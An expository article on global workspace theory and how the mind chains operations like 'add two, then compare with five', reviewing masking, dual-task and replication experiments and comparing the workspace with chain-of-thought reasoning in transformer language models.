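# Serial Chaining of Mental Steps in the Global Workspace and Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models

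## The global workspace, serial steps and how a language model computes

According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialised processes share information through a small common store, the global workspace. In this theory, the processes run side by side and mostly outside awareness, and the workspace makes one content at a time available to all of them. The theory's proponents also use it to explain how people think in several steps.

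Suppose a person sees a digit on a screen, adds two to it, and says whether the result is larger than five. If the digit is 4, she has to recognise it, add two to get 6, and then compare 6 with five. The 6 never appears on the screen; it is an intermediate result, which one operation produces and a later one needs. Chaining means using the output of one operation as the input of the next. If she skips the addition and compares the digit itself with five, she will wrongly answer "smaller" for 4 but still be right for 2, 6 or 8, so only 4 reveals the shortcut.

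A language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, can do the same task. It may answer "larger" straight away, or it may first write that 4 plus 2 makes 6 and continue from there. The second approach looks much like a person working through the steps. Whether the underlying organisation is similar depends on what the theory claims about the brain and how the model computes.

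### Processors, broadcast and ignition

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. According to the 2021 overview *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, the theory was meant to explain how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness can arise from a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, parallel and enormous in capacity. The term "global workspace" came from artificial intelligence, where it meant a fleeting memory that let a large collection of specialised programs work on a problem together.

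Baars's specialised processes are also called processors, or modules. One recognises faces and another finds the way in space, while the digit task would involve processors for recognising numerals, adding, comparing quantities and speaking. According to Dehaene's (2026) summary of the model in a lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, only a single coalition of processors sends its output to the workspace at any moment. The workspace then broadcasts this output to all the others, so even processors that had no part in producing it can read it.

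*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023), a report by nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, points out that the modules in global workspace theory only need to be specialised systems that can work in parallel. They need not be sealed off from one another's information or have functions fixed in advance. The workspace's limited capacity matters more. It must be smaller than the combined capacity of the modules that feed it, so something has to select what gets in. The report adds that this limit is useful, because a narrow shared channel uses fewer resources than a separate exchange between every pair of modules and forces them to put their results into a common format.

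The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a claim about neurons, which they called the global neuronal workspace. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) divides the brain's computation into two spaces: a set of specialised processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention, and a single workspace of heavily interconnected neurons whose long fibres link distant parts of the cortex. Workspace neurons become active when the processors alone are not enough for a task, and they then control the processors from the top down, mobilising some and suppressing others.

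*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the J-space, a workspace-like set of representations that Anthropic researchers found in a language model. Dehaene and Naccache recall that the 1998 workspace proposal grew out of the Stroop test, in which a person sees a word such as "green" in red ink and has to name the ink colour. Reading is automatic and pushes towards the wrong answer. On the 1998 account, the workspace suppresses the reading processor and favours the colour processor.

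An earlier paper by the same pair, *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001), ties the workspace to multi-step tasks. They observe that much processing happens without consciousness, but argue that some kinds cannot, including holding information for some time and combining operations in new ways. The digit task needs both. Most people are practiced at adding and at comparing, but hardly anyone has a ready-made routine for "add two, then compare with five", and the 6 has to be held between the two operations.

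Entry into the workspace is abrupt, and theorists call it ignition. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness sets off a wave of activity in specialised circuits that soon dies away. When a stimulus crosses the threshold, Dehaene and Naccache write, activity suddenly amplifies itself after about 250 milliseconds and becomes sustained across the prefrontal cortex and many other regions. A stimulus exactly at threshold produces sustained activity on some trials and a wave that dies away on others, with rarely anything in between.

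Dehaene's lecture *Putting neurons in culture* describes an experiment with Antoine Del Cul that looked for this threshold. They showed people a digit for 16 milliseconds, then a masking pattern after a variable delay. As the delay increased, the digit's reported visibility stayed low and then rose steeply. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a series of brain waves, but only a late one, at around 370 milliseconds, showed a similar jump. This is decent evidence that something all-or-none happens late in processing, but taken alone it cannot settle whether the late wave is the entry into a workspace or a consequence of getting ready to report.

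Once a piece of information has entered the workspace, a person can report it, reason with it and use it to control what she does. This availability is called conscious access, and it is defined functionally, by what the rest of the system can do with the information. While one content occupies the workspace, others are delayed or go unnoticed, as when people busy with one task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

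### Turing's picture of calculation

The idea that calculation is a chain of small steps is older than global workspace theory. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing compared a man computing a number to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions. The machine reads a paper tape divided into squares, each of which can hold a symbol. It scans one square at a time and is "directly aware", as Turing put it, only of the symbol in that square. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine its next step, and it can only write or erase a symbol, move the tape, or change its condition. Turing argued that these operations include all those people use to compute a number.

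In his lecture Dehaene treats this as a set of postulates about the mind. Mental objects are discrete symbols, and only one of them is in awareness at a time. The mind has a small stock of elementary operations, which run without awareness. A person does anything else by consciously executing a series of these operations. On this reading the digit task is a three-line program. The person is aware of having a 4, then a 6, then the answer "larger", but not of how the addition turned the 4 into a 6.

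A serial computer is plainly the wrong model for the whole brain, as Dehaene says. The brain's roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections all work at once. It is good at tasks that were hardest for early computer programs, such as recognising faces, and bad at tasks that were easy for them, such as multiplying 357 by 456. Even when comparing numbers, people don't work the way a programmer would write the task. When they judge whether a two-digit number is larger or smaller than 65, they are slower and make more errors the closer it is to 65. A program that compared symbols would check the tens digit first and need the second digit only for numbers in the sixties. People seem instead to convert the numeral into a graded quantity, something like a position on a line, where nearby positions are hard to tell apart.

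Dehaene applies Turing's description to only one level. When people perform complex calculations, adding up the durations of the elementary operations, with allowance for branching points, predicts their total response time well. In some tasks that take conscious effort, the brain operates as "a very slow serial machine", although its hardware is parallel. Perception and movement can overlap with other work, but a central stage between them carries out mental operations one at a time.

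In Dehaene's account, part of the slowness comes from how each step works. A network in the frontal and parietal cortex recruits the processors that the step needs. Their output is noisy, so the network accumulates it until the total favours one category strongly enough to reach a threshold. The result is a discrete decision, such as 6, rather than activity spread around 6. The lecture justifies this with the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that errors add up in a long calculation and later operations amplify the early ones. Rounding to a definite symbol after every step stops small errors from carrying over to the next. The workspace then broadcasts the symbol so that the next set of processors can start from it.

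This is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the lecture lists among its open questions how the brain "pipes" the result of one operation into another. Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene used the digit task to study that question in the laboratory. They tested whether people can chain two operations on a digit they have not consciously seen.

### How a language model gets from one word to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes all the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing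 it, a later layer can use what an earlier layer added.

One part of a layer processes each position separately, and another part, attention, moves information between positions. As Butlin and colleagues describe it, attention computes three new vectors from the vector at each position, called a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer multiplies the query q_i with the key k_j at each position j and gives that position a weight proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the number of components in each query and key. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values v_j. In a model that writes text, j can only be i or an earlier position. For example, attention is how the content of a noun reaches the word "it" forty tokens later.

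A forward pass is one run through the whole stack. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next one.

Chaining depends on the directions in which information can travel through the model. Within a position, information moves only up through the layers. Attention carries it to later positions at the same layer, so layer 5 at a later position cannot use what an earlier position held at layer 20, although layer 20 can. Only the chosen token returns from the top layer to the bottom, where it becomes input to the next pass.

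Suppose the model has to answer the digit question with a single word, and that it does the task in two steps. Some layers must produce the 6, and the layers that compare it with five must come after them. A comparison circuit in an earlier layer can't use the 6. If the model writes "6" first, this constraint goes away, because the 6 is now an input and every layer can work on it. Intermediate steps that a model writes and then conditions on are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before it answers. This training strengthens whatever ways of writing led to good answers. Some researchers also build models that feed a vector back into the layers in place of a word, which creates a loop without text.

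Dehaene and Naccache see the one-way pass through a model's layers as a key difference from the brain, where loops between regions keep the content of the workspace active. They add that two features of language models may reduce this difference. Successive layers carry out serial computations, so depth could stand in for time, and a model that keeps producing tokens has a loop because it takes its own output back in as input.

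### The successive-query criterion

To say whether a loop of this sort resembles a workspace, one needs a statement of what a workspace does that is not about neurons. Butlin and colleagues supply one. They went through the main scientific theories of consciousness and derived from each a list of "indicator properties", phrased in computational terms so that one can look for them in an AI system. Global workspace theory yields four, and each builds on the one before:

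- GWT-1 asks for several specialised systems that can work in parallel.
- GWT-2 adds a workspace of limited capacity, with a mechanism that selects what enters.
- GWT-3 adds global broadcast, so that every module can read what the workspace holds.
- GWT-4 adds "state-dependent attention", which has to let the system query one module after another through the workspace and so carry out complex tasks.

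GWT-4, the successive-query criterion, addresses a gap in the other three. A system could meet those three by repeatedly selecting and broadcasting the strongest signal, yet make no progress on a task. For controlled work, the selection has to depend on the system's current state as well as on outside input. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), a paper on workspace theory and language agents, says that information in the workspace can control what further information enters it. After the addition, for example, the 6 and the goal of the task should trigger the comparison, whatever else is on the screen.

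Butlin and colleagues give the example of planning a dinner party, which involves looking in the fridge, recalling what the guests like, imagining how a dish would taste and judging how hard it would be to cook. The workspace would hold the goal and perhaps short summaries of interim conclusions, and pass queries and responses between the modules. Global broadcast makes state-dependent selection easy to build, since information already flows from the workspace back to the modules. But they add that the system as a whole needs suitable training to produce useful sequences.

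Not all workspace theorists require this much. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai, who proposed a way to build a workspace from neural networks, mention top-down selection but leave it out of their conditions, as *A Case for AI Consciousness* notes. According to the same paper, it is unclear how much processing state-dependent attention requires. A later article on the indicator method, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025; printed in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026), treats indicators as evidence that informs one's degree of belief about a system, rather than as a test that a system passes or fails. Meeting the criterion would not settle whether a system experiences anything.

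The words "query" and "attention" in the criterion are easy to confuse with the transformer terms. A "query" to a module is a request for a piece of work, such as an addition, whereas a query in a transformer layer is a vector used to weight other positions. Transformer attention is not evidence of a workspace. Butlin and colleagues stress that it weights its inputs by degrees, with nothing like ignition, and they cite transformers as an example of the pairwise exchange that a limited workspace would avoid.

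So the presence of attention layers doesn't settle the comparison, which has to consider the whole loop of writing and rereading. According to the theory, the 4 enters the brain's workspace, the adding processor takes it up and returns a 6, and the 6 becomes the shared content that the comparing processor reads. In the model, a forward pass produces a "6", the token joins the text, and later passes read it. For this loop to have the structure of successive queries through a limited shared workspace, something in the model would have to act as the processors, and the written 6 would have to determine which of them acts next. The text would also have to count as a limited store, but the 4 remains there after the 6 has appeared, and attention can go back to it at any time. In that respect, a chain of thought is more like Turing's tape than Baars's workspace.

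## Experiments on chained arithmetic

In Sackur and Dehaene's study of the digit task, *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), people added two to a digit or subtracted two from it, then compared the result with five. The task has only one intermediate result, so an experimenter can ask at any moment whether the comparison uses that result or something else.

Sackur and Dehaene ran four experiments that examined the steps of the task in different ways. They found that people carry out the two operations roughly in sequence, but the comparison seems to begin before the addition has finished, and at first works on the digit on the screen. They also found that people can apply either operation to a digit they have not consciously seen, but cannot chain the two.

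### Which number enters the comparison

Chronometric analysis uses response times to infer the steps that produced them. If the task is strictly serial, the total time is the sum of the times for seeing the digit, adding, comparing and responding, and the comparison time should depend only on the result of the addition. Comparisons are slower for numbers near the reference, five, and this slowdown can be used to identify which number was compared. For example, if the digit is 2 and the instruction is to add two, the digit is three away from five and easy to judge, while the sum, 4, is only one away and hard. An experimenter can therefore check whether response times depend on the digit's distance from five or the sum's.

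The cued-response method captures answers before they are finished, which ordinary response times cannot do. A signal tells the participant to answer at once, and the experimenter varies the delay between the digit and the signal. When the signal comes early, people must answer from whatever they have worked out so far, so their accuracy at each delay shows how the answer develops. For a 4 with the instruction to add two, a strictly serial process should produce guesses until the comparison has had time to work on the 6. If the comparison starts on the 4 instead, people should at first do worse than guessing, because they lean towards "smaller", and only later shift to "larger".

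In the priming method, another number, the prime, appears briefly before the digit that the participant has to respond to. If participants have already processed the prime, they are faster to give an answer that agrees with it, which can show how far the processing went. When the task is to add two and then compare the result with five, a prime of 4 should speed up the answer "smaller" if participants have only compared it with five, and "larger" if they added two first.

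From these experiments Sackur and Dehaene concluded that operations which should run one after the other in fact run partly in parallel. Whether the overlap does any harm depends on the digit:

| Task | Digit compared directly with five | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 plus two | smaller | larger (6) |
| 6 plus two | larger | larger (8) |
| 6 minus two | larger | smaller (4) |
| 4 minus two | smaller | smaller (2) |

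Psychologists call cases incongruent when the two answers disagree. If a participant adds two to 6, starting the comparison early does no harm, because 6 and 8 are both larger than five. If the starting digit is 4, the comparison begins to accumulate evidence for "smaller" and has to reverse when the sum, 6, becomes available.

A simple accumulator, of the kind Dehaene assumes for central decisions, can be used to estimate how the overlap affects response times. Suppose the comparison starts at time s and the sum becomes available at a later time r. Evidence builds up at a constant rate v, equally strong for the digit and the sum, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold a. A strictly serial process would answer at r + a/v. With the 6, all the evidence points the same way, so the answer comes at s + a/v, which is r − s earlier. With the 4, the accumulator moves the wrong way from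 s to r and needs just as long to return to zero, so the answer comes at r + (r − s) + a/v. Compared with a strictly serial process, an illustrative overlap of 100 ms would make the answer 100 ms faster for the 6 and 100 ms slower for the 4. If the overlap is long enough for the wrong evidence to reach the threshold, the person answers "smaller" before the sum is available.

This overlap is a problem if the Turing machine is taken literally, because a Turing machine never starts an instruction early on the wrong input. It is less of a problem for the global workspace. Once the 4 is in the workspace, every processor can read it, including the one that compares, and the participant already has the instruction to compare in mind. Delaying the comparison until the 6 replaces the 4 is part of the job of a router, the mechanism that decides which processor reads from or writes to the workspace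 next. The overlap suggests that the human router doesn't fully hold the comparison back. Sackur and Dehaene describe chaining as slow, effortful and imperfect. But a brain with no workspace, in which the visual system sent the digit directly to the comparison processor, would show the same overlap, so the timing results can't show whether there is a workspace.

Treating "add two" as a single operation is also a simplification. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger tracking reveals the covert stages of mental arithmetic*, asked adults to point to the results of single-digit additions and subtractions on a number line, and recorded the path of the finger. The finger starts moving while the person is still calculating, so its path can separate the successive stages of the calculation. *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion* (2020) used finger movements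 on a tablet to examine an earlier stage, the conversion of a written number into a quantity. The addition in the digit task therefore has steps of its own, and a comparison that starts "before the addition has finished" may overlap with only some of them.

### The price of passing a result on

People who do two unrelated tasks in quick succession are slower on the second. A chained task could be slow for this reason alone, even if passing the result from one step to the next took no extra time. Two behavioural experiments, with 13 and 19 participants, separated these two sources of delay. Participants did two speeded tasks in a row. The second task needed the result of the first in the chained condition and was unrelated to it in the independent condition.

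Chaining added time beyond the usual dual-task delay in both experiments. It also made response times more variable. The experimenters also checked for a simpler source of delay, having to move attention to a new location between the tasks. Among the independent pairs, this slowed the second response by 47 ms in the larger experiment and had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

The extra variability is a clue to where the delay arises. Some changes to a task slow people down without making their response times more variable. Writing a number as a word instead of a numeral, for example, adds a fairly constant delay to a comparison. According to Dehaene, this is because slower perception or movement adds a fixed delay, while a harder central decision adds variance because it accumulates noisy evidence for longer. On this reasoning, passing a result from one step to the next is additional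 central work, perhaps a small decision of its own. The variability is only modest evidence for this, since most mental operations become more variable as they get longer, and almost any added step would therefore be expected to increase variance.

### Chaining a digit that nobody saw

In the last of the four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene showed a 2, 4, 6 or 8 and masked it to keep it just below the threshold of visibility. Participants had to answer even if they thought they had seen nothing. According to the slides of Dehaene's lecture, the four tasks were to name the digit, do the arithmetic, compare the digit with five, or do the arithmetic and then the comparison.

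People performed above chance when naming the digit, adding or subtracting, and comparing, but at chance on the chained task. The analysis focused on incongruent trials because only those show whether people skipped the arithmetic and compared the unseen digit directly with five.

In the Paris lecture *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, Dehaene (2009) puts chaining among the "type C" processes, Jack and Shallice's term for processes that can handle a piece of information only if the person reports being aware of it. He also explains why a contrast between tasks is better evidence than a good score on a single task. When people do slightly better than chance on a masked stimulus, a sceptic can always say that the mask failed on a few trials and they saw the stimulus. But seeing the digit on those trials would have helped them with the chained task too. Their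 failure to chain therefore makes it more credible that they performed the single operations unconsciously.

Chance performance on incongruent trials alone is weaker evidence against unconscious chaining than it looks. People might chain the operations properly on a share c of these trials, compare the digit directly on a share d, and guess on the rest. They would be right whenever they chain, wrong whenever they compare directly, and right on half of their guesses, so their accuracy would be 1/2 + (c − d)/2. This equals chance when c and d are both zero, but also when people chain and compare directly equally often. On congruent trials, direct comparison gives the right answer, so accuracy would be 1/2 + (c + d)/2. If the shares are the same on both kinds of trial, adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1 gives c.

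Every added step also makes a weak signal harder to detect statistically, even if there is nothing special about chaining. As an invented example, suppose people produce the right sum for 40 percent of the masked digits, when guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The digit then contributes to the sum on about a fifth of trials. If all of those sums were used in the comparison, accuracy on the chained task would be 60 percent, where chance is 50 percent. If only half were used, accuracy would be 55 percent, and it would take about four times as many trials to distinguish it from chance.

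Another possible explanation is that the chained task requires people to suppress a response. Dehaene's lecture describes an experiment by Debner and Jacoby in which people were shown a word, then its first three letters, which they had to complete. When told to avoid the word they had been shown, people still used it on 15 percent of trials if it had been visible for half a second, and on 51 percent if it had been visible for only 50 ms. People who had not been shown the word used it on 34 percent. An unseen word pushes people towards a response, and they can't resist an influence they don't know about. The unseen 4 may likewise push them towards "smaller". In that case, people without awareness of the 4 would fail to suppress the shortcut, but the transfer of the 6 might still be possible. The distinction may not matter much to Dehaene, since the lecture treats suppression, keeping a result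 in mind and chaining as jobs of the same executive system, but it matters a good deal to the question of how results travel between processors.

Workspace theorists expect the transfer to fail too, because unconscious information doesn't last. Dehaene quotes Lionel Naccache's joke that the unconscious is structured like a decaying exponential. In their theory, only the workspace can hold the 6 until it is needed for the comparison. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) builds this idea into a simulation of the task.

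The same argument makes the success with single additions harder to explain. Unconscious effects usually last a few hundred milliseconds, and psychologists commonly assume that an addition takes at least 800 milliseconds. Perhaps adding two to a single digit is closer to recalling a memorised fact than to calculating.

If people could name the masked digits better than chance, "unseen" must mean that they reported seeing nothing, not that they were unable to identify the digits. This affects how the results compare with those of many other researchers, who exclude any participant who identifies the hidden stimulus more often than chance. By that standard, some of the people who failed to chain would count as aware of the digits, which, if anything, makes their failure more striking.

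### What a hidden number can do

Besides Sackur and Dehaene's work, an experiment by Naccache and Dehaene, summarised in slides from the Collège de France (2009), provides evidence that a single comparison can run without awareness. People responded to a visible number after a masked number word such as "SIX" or "FOUR", and they were faster when both numbers called for the same response. The difference was 22 ms for hidden numbers that also appeared as visible targets, and 10 ms for numbers that never did. Participants who had pressed the same key for a visible 6 many times might connect its shape directly with the key. They could not have learned such a connection for a number that was never a target, so to produce the 10 ms effect they must have processed the hidden word's meaning.

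Another experiment showed people four masked digits at once, followed by four visible ones. Participants judged whether the mean or, in other cases, the sum of the visible digits was above or below a reference value. The masked digits jointly influenced the decision, in line with the instruction the person was following. This could reflect unconscious chaining, with a calculation followed by a comparison. But each masked digit could also have separately biased the decision towards "larger" or "smaller". These biases would add up without any processor having to compute a mean and pass it on.

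Even the simple priming effects are disputed. Researchers usually argue in two steps: participants do no better than chance when asked about the hidden number directly, yet the number changes their response times, so they must have processed it unconsciously. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Number processing outside awareness?* that this reasoning leads to spurious claims. The two measures are not on the same scale. A difference of 10 ms can be highly significant when averaged over many trials but tiny on any single trial. If a person's response times have a standard deviation of 60 ms, a 10 ms difference would let an observer guess correctly on only about 53 percent of trials whether the hidden number agreed with the target. In a short direct test, a participant who could consciously tell the hidden numbers apart 53 percent of the time would look like someone who was guessing.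 So response times may contain no more information about the hidden number than the direct answers do. Sackur and Dehaene's last experiment is less exposed to this objection because it measured all four tasks in the same way, by the accuracy of forced choices.

### The dispute over unconscious arithmetic

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) reported the opposite of Sackur and Dehaene's result. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, they wrote that people can solve equations with several steps, such as 9 − 3 − 4, without knowing that an equation is there. Solving this one in the usual order means using the result of the first subtraction, 6, in the second, so people who did this unconsciously would be chaining operations unconsciously.

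The group thought that earlier methods had not allowed enough time for unconscious processing. They used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye is shown the equation and the other a rapidly changing pattern. The pattern dominates what the person sees, so the equation can stay in view for a second or two without being noticed. After half a second with only a fixation mark, a visible number appeared, and the participant had to say it aloud as fast as possible. If people said the number faster when it was the solution to the hidden equation, they had presumably solved the equation. The visible number was never one of the digits in the equation or a partial solution like the 6.

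In the first of these experiments, the hidden equation lasted 1,700 or 2,000 ms. People said a number faster when it was the solution to a hidden subtraction. Sklar and colleagues estimated this advantage at about 15 ms for someone at chance on the awareness test. They found no advantage for additions. They suspected that people solve additions faster, so that the solution had already faded by the time the number appeared, and they shortened the exposure to 1,000 or 1,300 ms. The estimated advantage for subtractions was then about 20 ms, but there was still none for additions, contrary to what their explanation predicted.

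They then had participants judge visible statements such as 9 + 6 = 15 instead, after a hidden 8 + 7. Participants made errors on 3.2 percent of trials when the results matched and 4.4 percent when they didn't (p = 0.041). This is some evidence for unconscious addition, but adding only two numbers doesn't require chaining steps.

Sklar and colleagues excluded many participants from their results. In the first subtraction experiment, they dropped 21 of the 42 people for scoring better than chance on the awareness test and four more for reporting that they had noticed something, which left 17. In the experiment with shorter exposures, they kept 30 of 65. As a group, those 30 still scored above chance on the test, although people with higher scores showed smaller effects. Excluding people afterwards is risky because the test is noisy. It had 64 trials, so a participant who can really answer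 55 percent of the questions correctly will usually pass as unaware. Some of the supposedly unconscious effect may come from such participants.

Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) describes how Andrew Karpinski of Temple University and colleagues repeated the arithmetic part of the study and published the result in 2016. They reported unconscious addition but no unconscious subtraction, the reverse of the original finding. The psychologists Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann were puzzled, so they asked both groups for their data and received them.

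Moors and Hesselmann reproduced the results that Sklar's group had published, but the evidence for priming weakened when they allowed for the fact that some numbers are quicker to say than others, whatever came before them. In this analysis, the data from the long exposures only slightly favoured a priming effect for subtractions over no effect, and when they analysed additions and subtractions together, the best statistical model had no priming effect.

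The researchers also tested whether response times increased with distance from the hidden answer. Numbers prime their neighbours, so a person who has unconsciously arrived at 2 should be a little quicker to say 3 than to say 6. The response times showed no sign of this. Finally, the researchers used two methods to guess from each response time whether the visible number was the solution of the hidden subtraction. One method was right on 51 percent of trials and the other on 53 percent.

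The replication had a simpler problem, which Moors and Hesselmann noticed while going through its data. Its average response times were wrong because Karpinski's template had divided by the wrong number of trials. With the correct number, the effect was 0.01 standard deviations for additions and 0.02 for subtractions, neither distinguishable from zero (p = 0.92 and p = 0.82). Karpinski took full responsibility and asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did. In the retraction letter he called the results a failure to replicate.

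*A direct replication* (2018), by Karpinski and colleagues, again has 94 participants and a hidden exposure of 1,300 ms, but it reports unconscious subtraction, "albeit the effect is weak". A database of replications, FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, therefore lists the original study as successfully replicated, which is hard to reconcile with the retraction letter. According to Retraction Watch, the 2018 article is the retracted replication republished, so the same experiment has supported unconscious addition, then no unconscious arithmetic, and then weak unconscious subtraction. Because the effect depends on how the averages are calculated, it is poor evidence for claims about what the unconscious can do.

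Even a solid effect would not prove that people chain the steps. The three digits in 9 − 3 − 4 could all raise or lower a rough sense of quantity at the same time, as the four hidden digits may have done in the averaging experiment. People could then reach an estimate near 2 without computing the intermediate result of 6, even unconsciously.

François Ric and Dominique Muller challenged the workspace theory more directly in 2012, when they reported that people can follow an instruction they haven't consciously seen. They hid a word that told participants either to add two numbers or only to "represent" them, then hid the numbers, for instance 2 and 3. Participants then found it easier to respond to a visible 5, but only if the hidden word had told them to add. This effect would require people to read the instruction unconsciously, keep it in mind, apply it to the numbers and remember the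 sum for more than a second.

Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, tried to repeat this in a registered report, a study whose methods reviewers approve before data collection. In their first experiment, the word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 ms and the two digits for 20 ms, with masks before and after. A 1,200 ms mask followed, and then a digit or a letter, which participants had to classify as a digit or a letter. They tested whether people would classify a digit faster if it was the sum of the two earlier digits, and whether this would happen only after "add".

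The effect did not replicate. The interaction between instruction and sum accounted for 0.2 percent of the relevant variance (p = 0.66), compared with 16 percent in the original data. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. These results come from only 126 of the 269 participants, but the exclusions are less worrying here because dropping participants in this way tends to create false effects, and there was no effect here. The result also held in a larger sample of 195.

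After every trial, participants in this experiment had to rate how much they had seen, which might have distracted them. So Tal and Mudrik ran a second experiment without the ratings, much closer to the original but with three times as many trials, and again found no effect.

The failed replication doesn't contradict Sackur and Dehaene's finding that people can add two to an unseen digit. Sackur and Dehaene's participants knew the task, and only the digit was hidden. An instruction that a person has consciously understood can prepare a processor to handle whatever arrives. Ric and Muller's participants would have had to set up the processor unconsciously as well. In his 2009 lecture, Dehaene accepts that hidden stimuli have some influence on control, such as the choice of a strategy or the inhibition of an action, but he describes both effects as minuscule and says that such control has never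 carried over to the next trial.

The dispute affects the claim that chaining needs conscious access, but not the timing results, because the overlap between steps and the extra time needed to pass on a result were measured with visible digits. Tal and Mudrik conclude that consciousness may be necessary for flexible tasks of this kind. Their caution is justified, because failing to find unconscious chaining doesn't show that it is impossible, and the direct evidence from the digit task is a score at chance. Still, a single robust demonstration of unconscious chaining would refute the claim, and researchers have been trying to produce one since at least 2012. Their best result so far is a weak effect for subtraction, from an experiment that its authors once withdrew.

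## The bottleneck that makes mental steps run one at a time

People struggle to run two mental operations at once, even when neither needs the other's result. Suppose someone hears a tone and presses a key with her left hand to show whether it is high or low. Then a number appears, and she presses a key with her right hand to show whether it is larger than 45. She can do either task alone in well under a second. But if the number appears soon after the tone, her response to the number is delayed, often by several hundred milliseconds, while her response to the tone is hardly affected.

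Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* traces the idea to early work by Telford and Welford. The delay occurs even when the two tasks use different senses and different hands. It also affects tasks involving working memory or mental rotation, according to *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025). Dehaene and Naccache attribute the delay to the limited capacity of the global workspace. If they are right, the same limit forces the steps of a chained task to run one at a time.

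### Working out the delay

The standard explanation, which Harold Pashler put forward in 1984, divides each task into a perceptual stage P, a central stage C that links what was perceived to a response, and a motor stage M. Only the central stage is a bottleneck. It handles one task at a time while the other waits.

The gap between the two stimuli is the stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA. When the second stimulus appears, the first task still needs P1 + C1 − SOA to get through its central stage. The second task also needs P2 for its own perception. Its central stage can begin after the longer of these two times, so its response time, counted from the second stimulus, is

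RT2 = max(P1 + C1 − SOA, P2) + C2 + M2

Suppose that in both tasks P takes 150 ms, C 200 ms and M 150 ms, so that either task alone takes 500 ms. If the second stimulus follows the first by 50 ms, the central stage becomes free 300 ms after the second stimulus appears. Perception of that stimulus takes only 150 ms, so the second task is held up for another 150 ms, and the response comes after 300 + 200 + 150 = 650 ms. With a gap of 400 ms, the central stage is free when the second stimulus appears, and the response takes 500 ms. The delay disappears once the gap reaches P1 + C1 − P2, here 200 ms. Below that, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to RT2.

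An experimenter can use the formula to find out which stage a difficulty affects. The table shows RT2 in the example when one stage takes 50 ms longer:

| Stage that takes 50 ms longer | RT2 at a 50 ms gap | RT2 at a 400 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 ms | 500 ms |
| Perception in the second task | 650 ms | 550 ms |
| Central or motor stage of the second task | 700 ms | 550 ms |
| Perception or central stage of the first task | 700 ms | 500 ms |
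| Motor stage of the first task | 650 ms | 500 ms |

Slower perception in the second task does not delay the second response at the short gap, because the extra processing fills time that would otherwise be idle. The experimenter has to run the tasks in both orders to tell all three stages apart.

### The stage that waits is the one that decides

In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) did this with the tone and number tasks described above. Sixteen people did the tone task first and another sixteen did the number task first, with gaps of up to 1,025 ms. The experimenters made the number task harder by writing the number as a word, choosing a number close to 45, or asking for two taps on the key instead of one.

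When the number task came second, a number close to 45 slowed the response by 86 ms at short gaps and 92 ms at long ones, and a second tap added 255 ms at short gaps and 215 ms at long ones. Writing the number as a word added 68 ms at long gaps but made no reliable difference at short ones. When the number task came first, words also delayed the response to the tone by 87 ms and close numbers delayed it by 100 ms, but only at short gaps. The second tap added 175 ms to the number task and did not delay the tone task. Reading the number therefore belongs to the perceptual stage, comparing it with 45 to the central stage, and tapping to the motor stage.

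The variability of the response times points to the same stage. Ten other people did the number task alone. A second tap raised their average response time by 249 ms but the standard deviation by only about 1 ms, whereas a number close to 45 raised the average by 41 ms and the standard deviation by 19 ms. Sigman and Dehaene explain this with a random walk, in which the evidence V changes by dV = α dt + σ dz until it reaches a threshold of 1. The first term is the average rate at which evidence builds up, α, multiplied by the time step, and the second is noise. The walk takes 1/α on average. For numbers close to 45, α is smaller, so the walk is longer and more variable. In the fitted model, distance from 45 changed the duration of the walk, while notation and taps changed only a fixed delay added to it. In the easiest version of the task, the walk took about 550 ms, and perception and movement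 together took 180 ms.

So the part of the task that has to wait is also the part that accumulates evidence towards a decision. The match is convincing because two methods that could have given different results identified the same stage, although the experiment varied only one factor per stage. It is less clear why accumulation should be serial, since two accumulators could in principle run side by side. Sigman and Dehaene suggest that tasks share a single frontal and parietal system for accumulation, and that whichever task is running takes over the whole system. *The Brain's Router* simulates such a system with model neurons.

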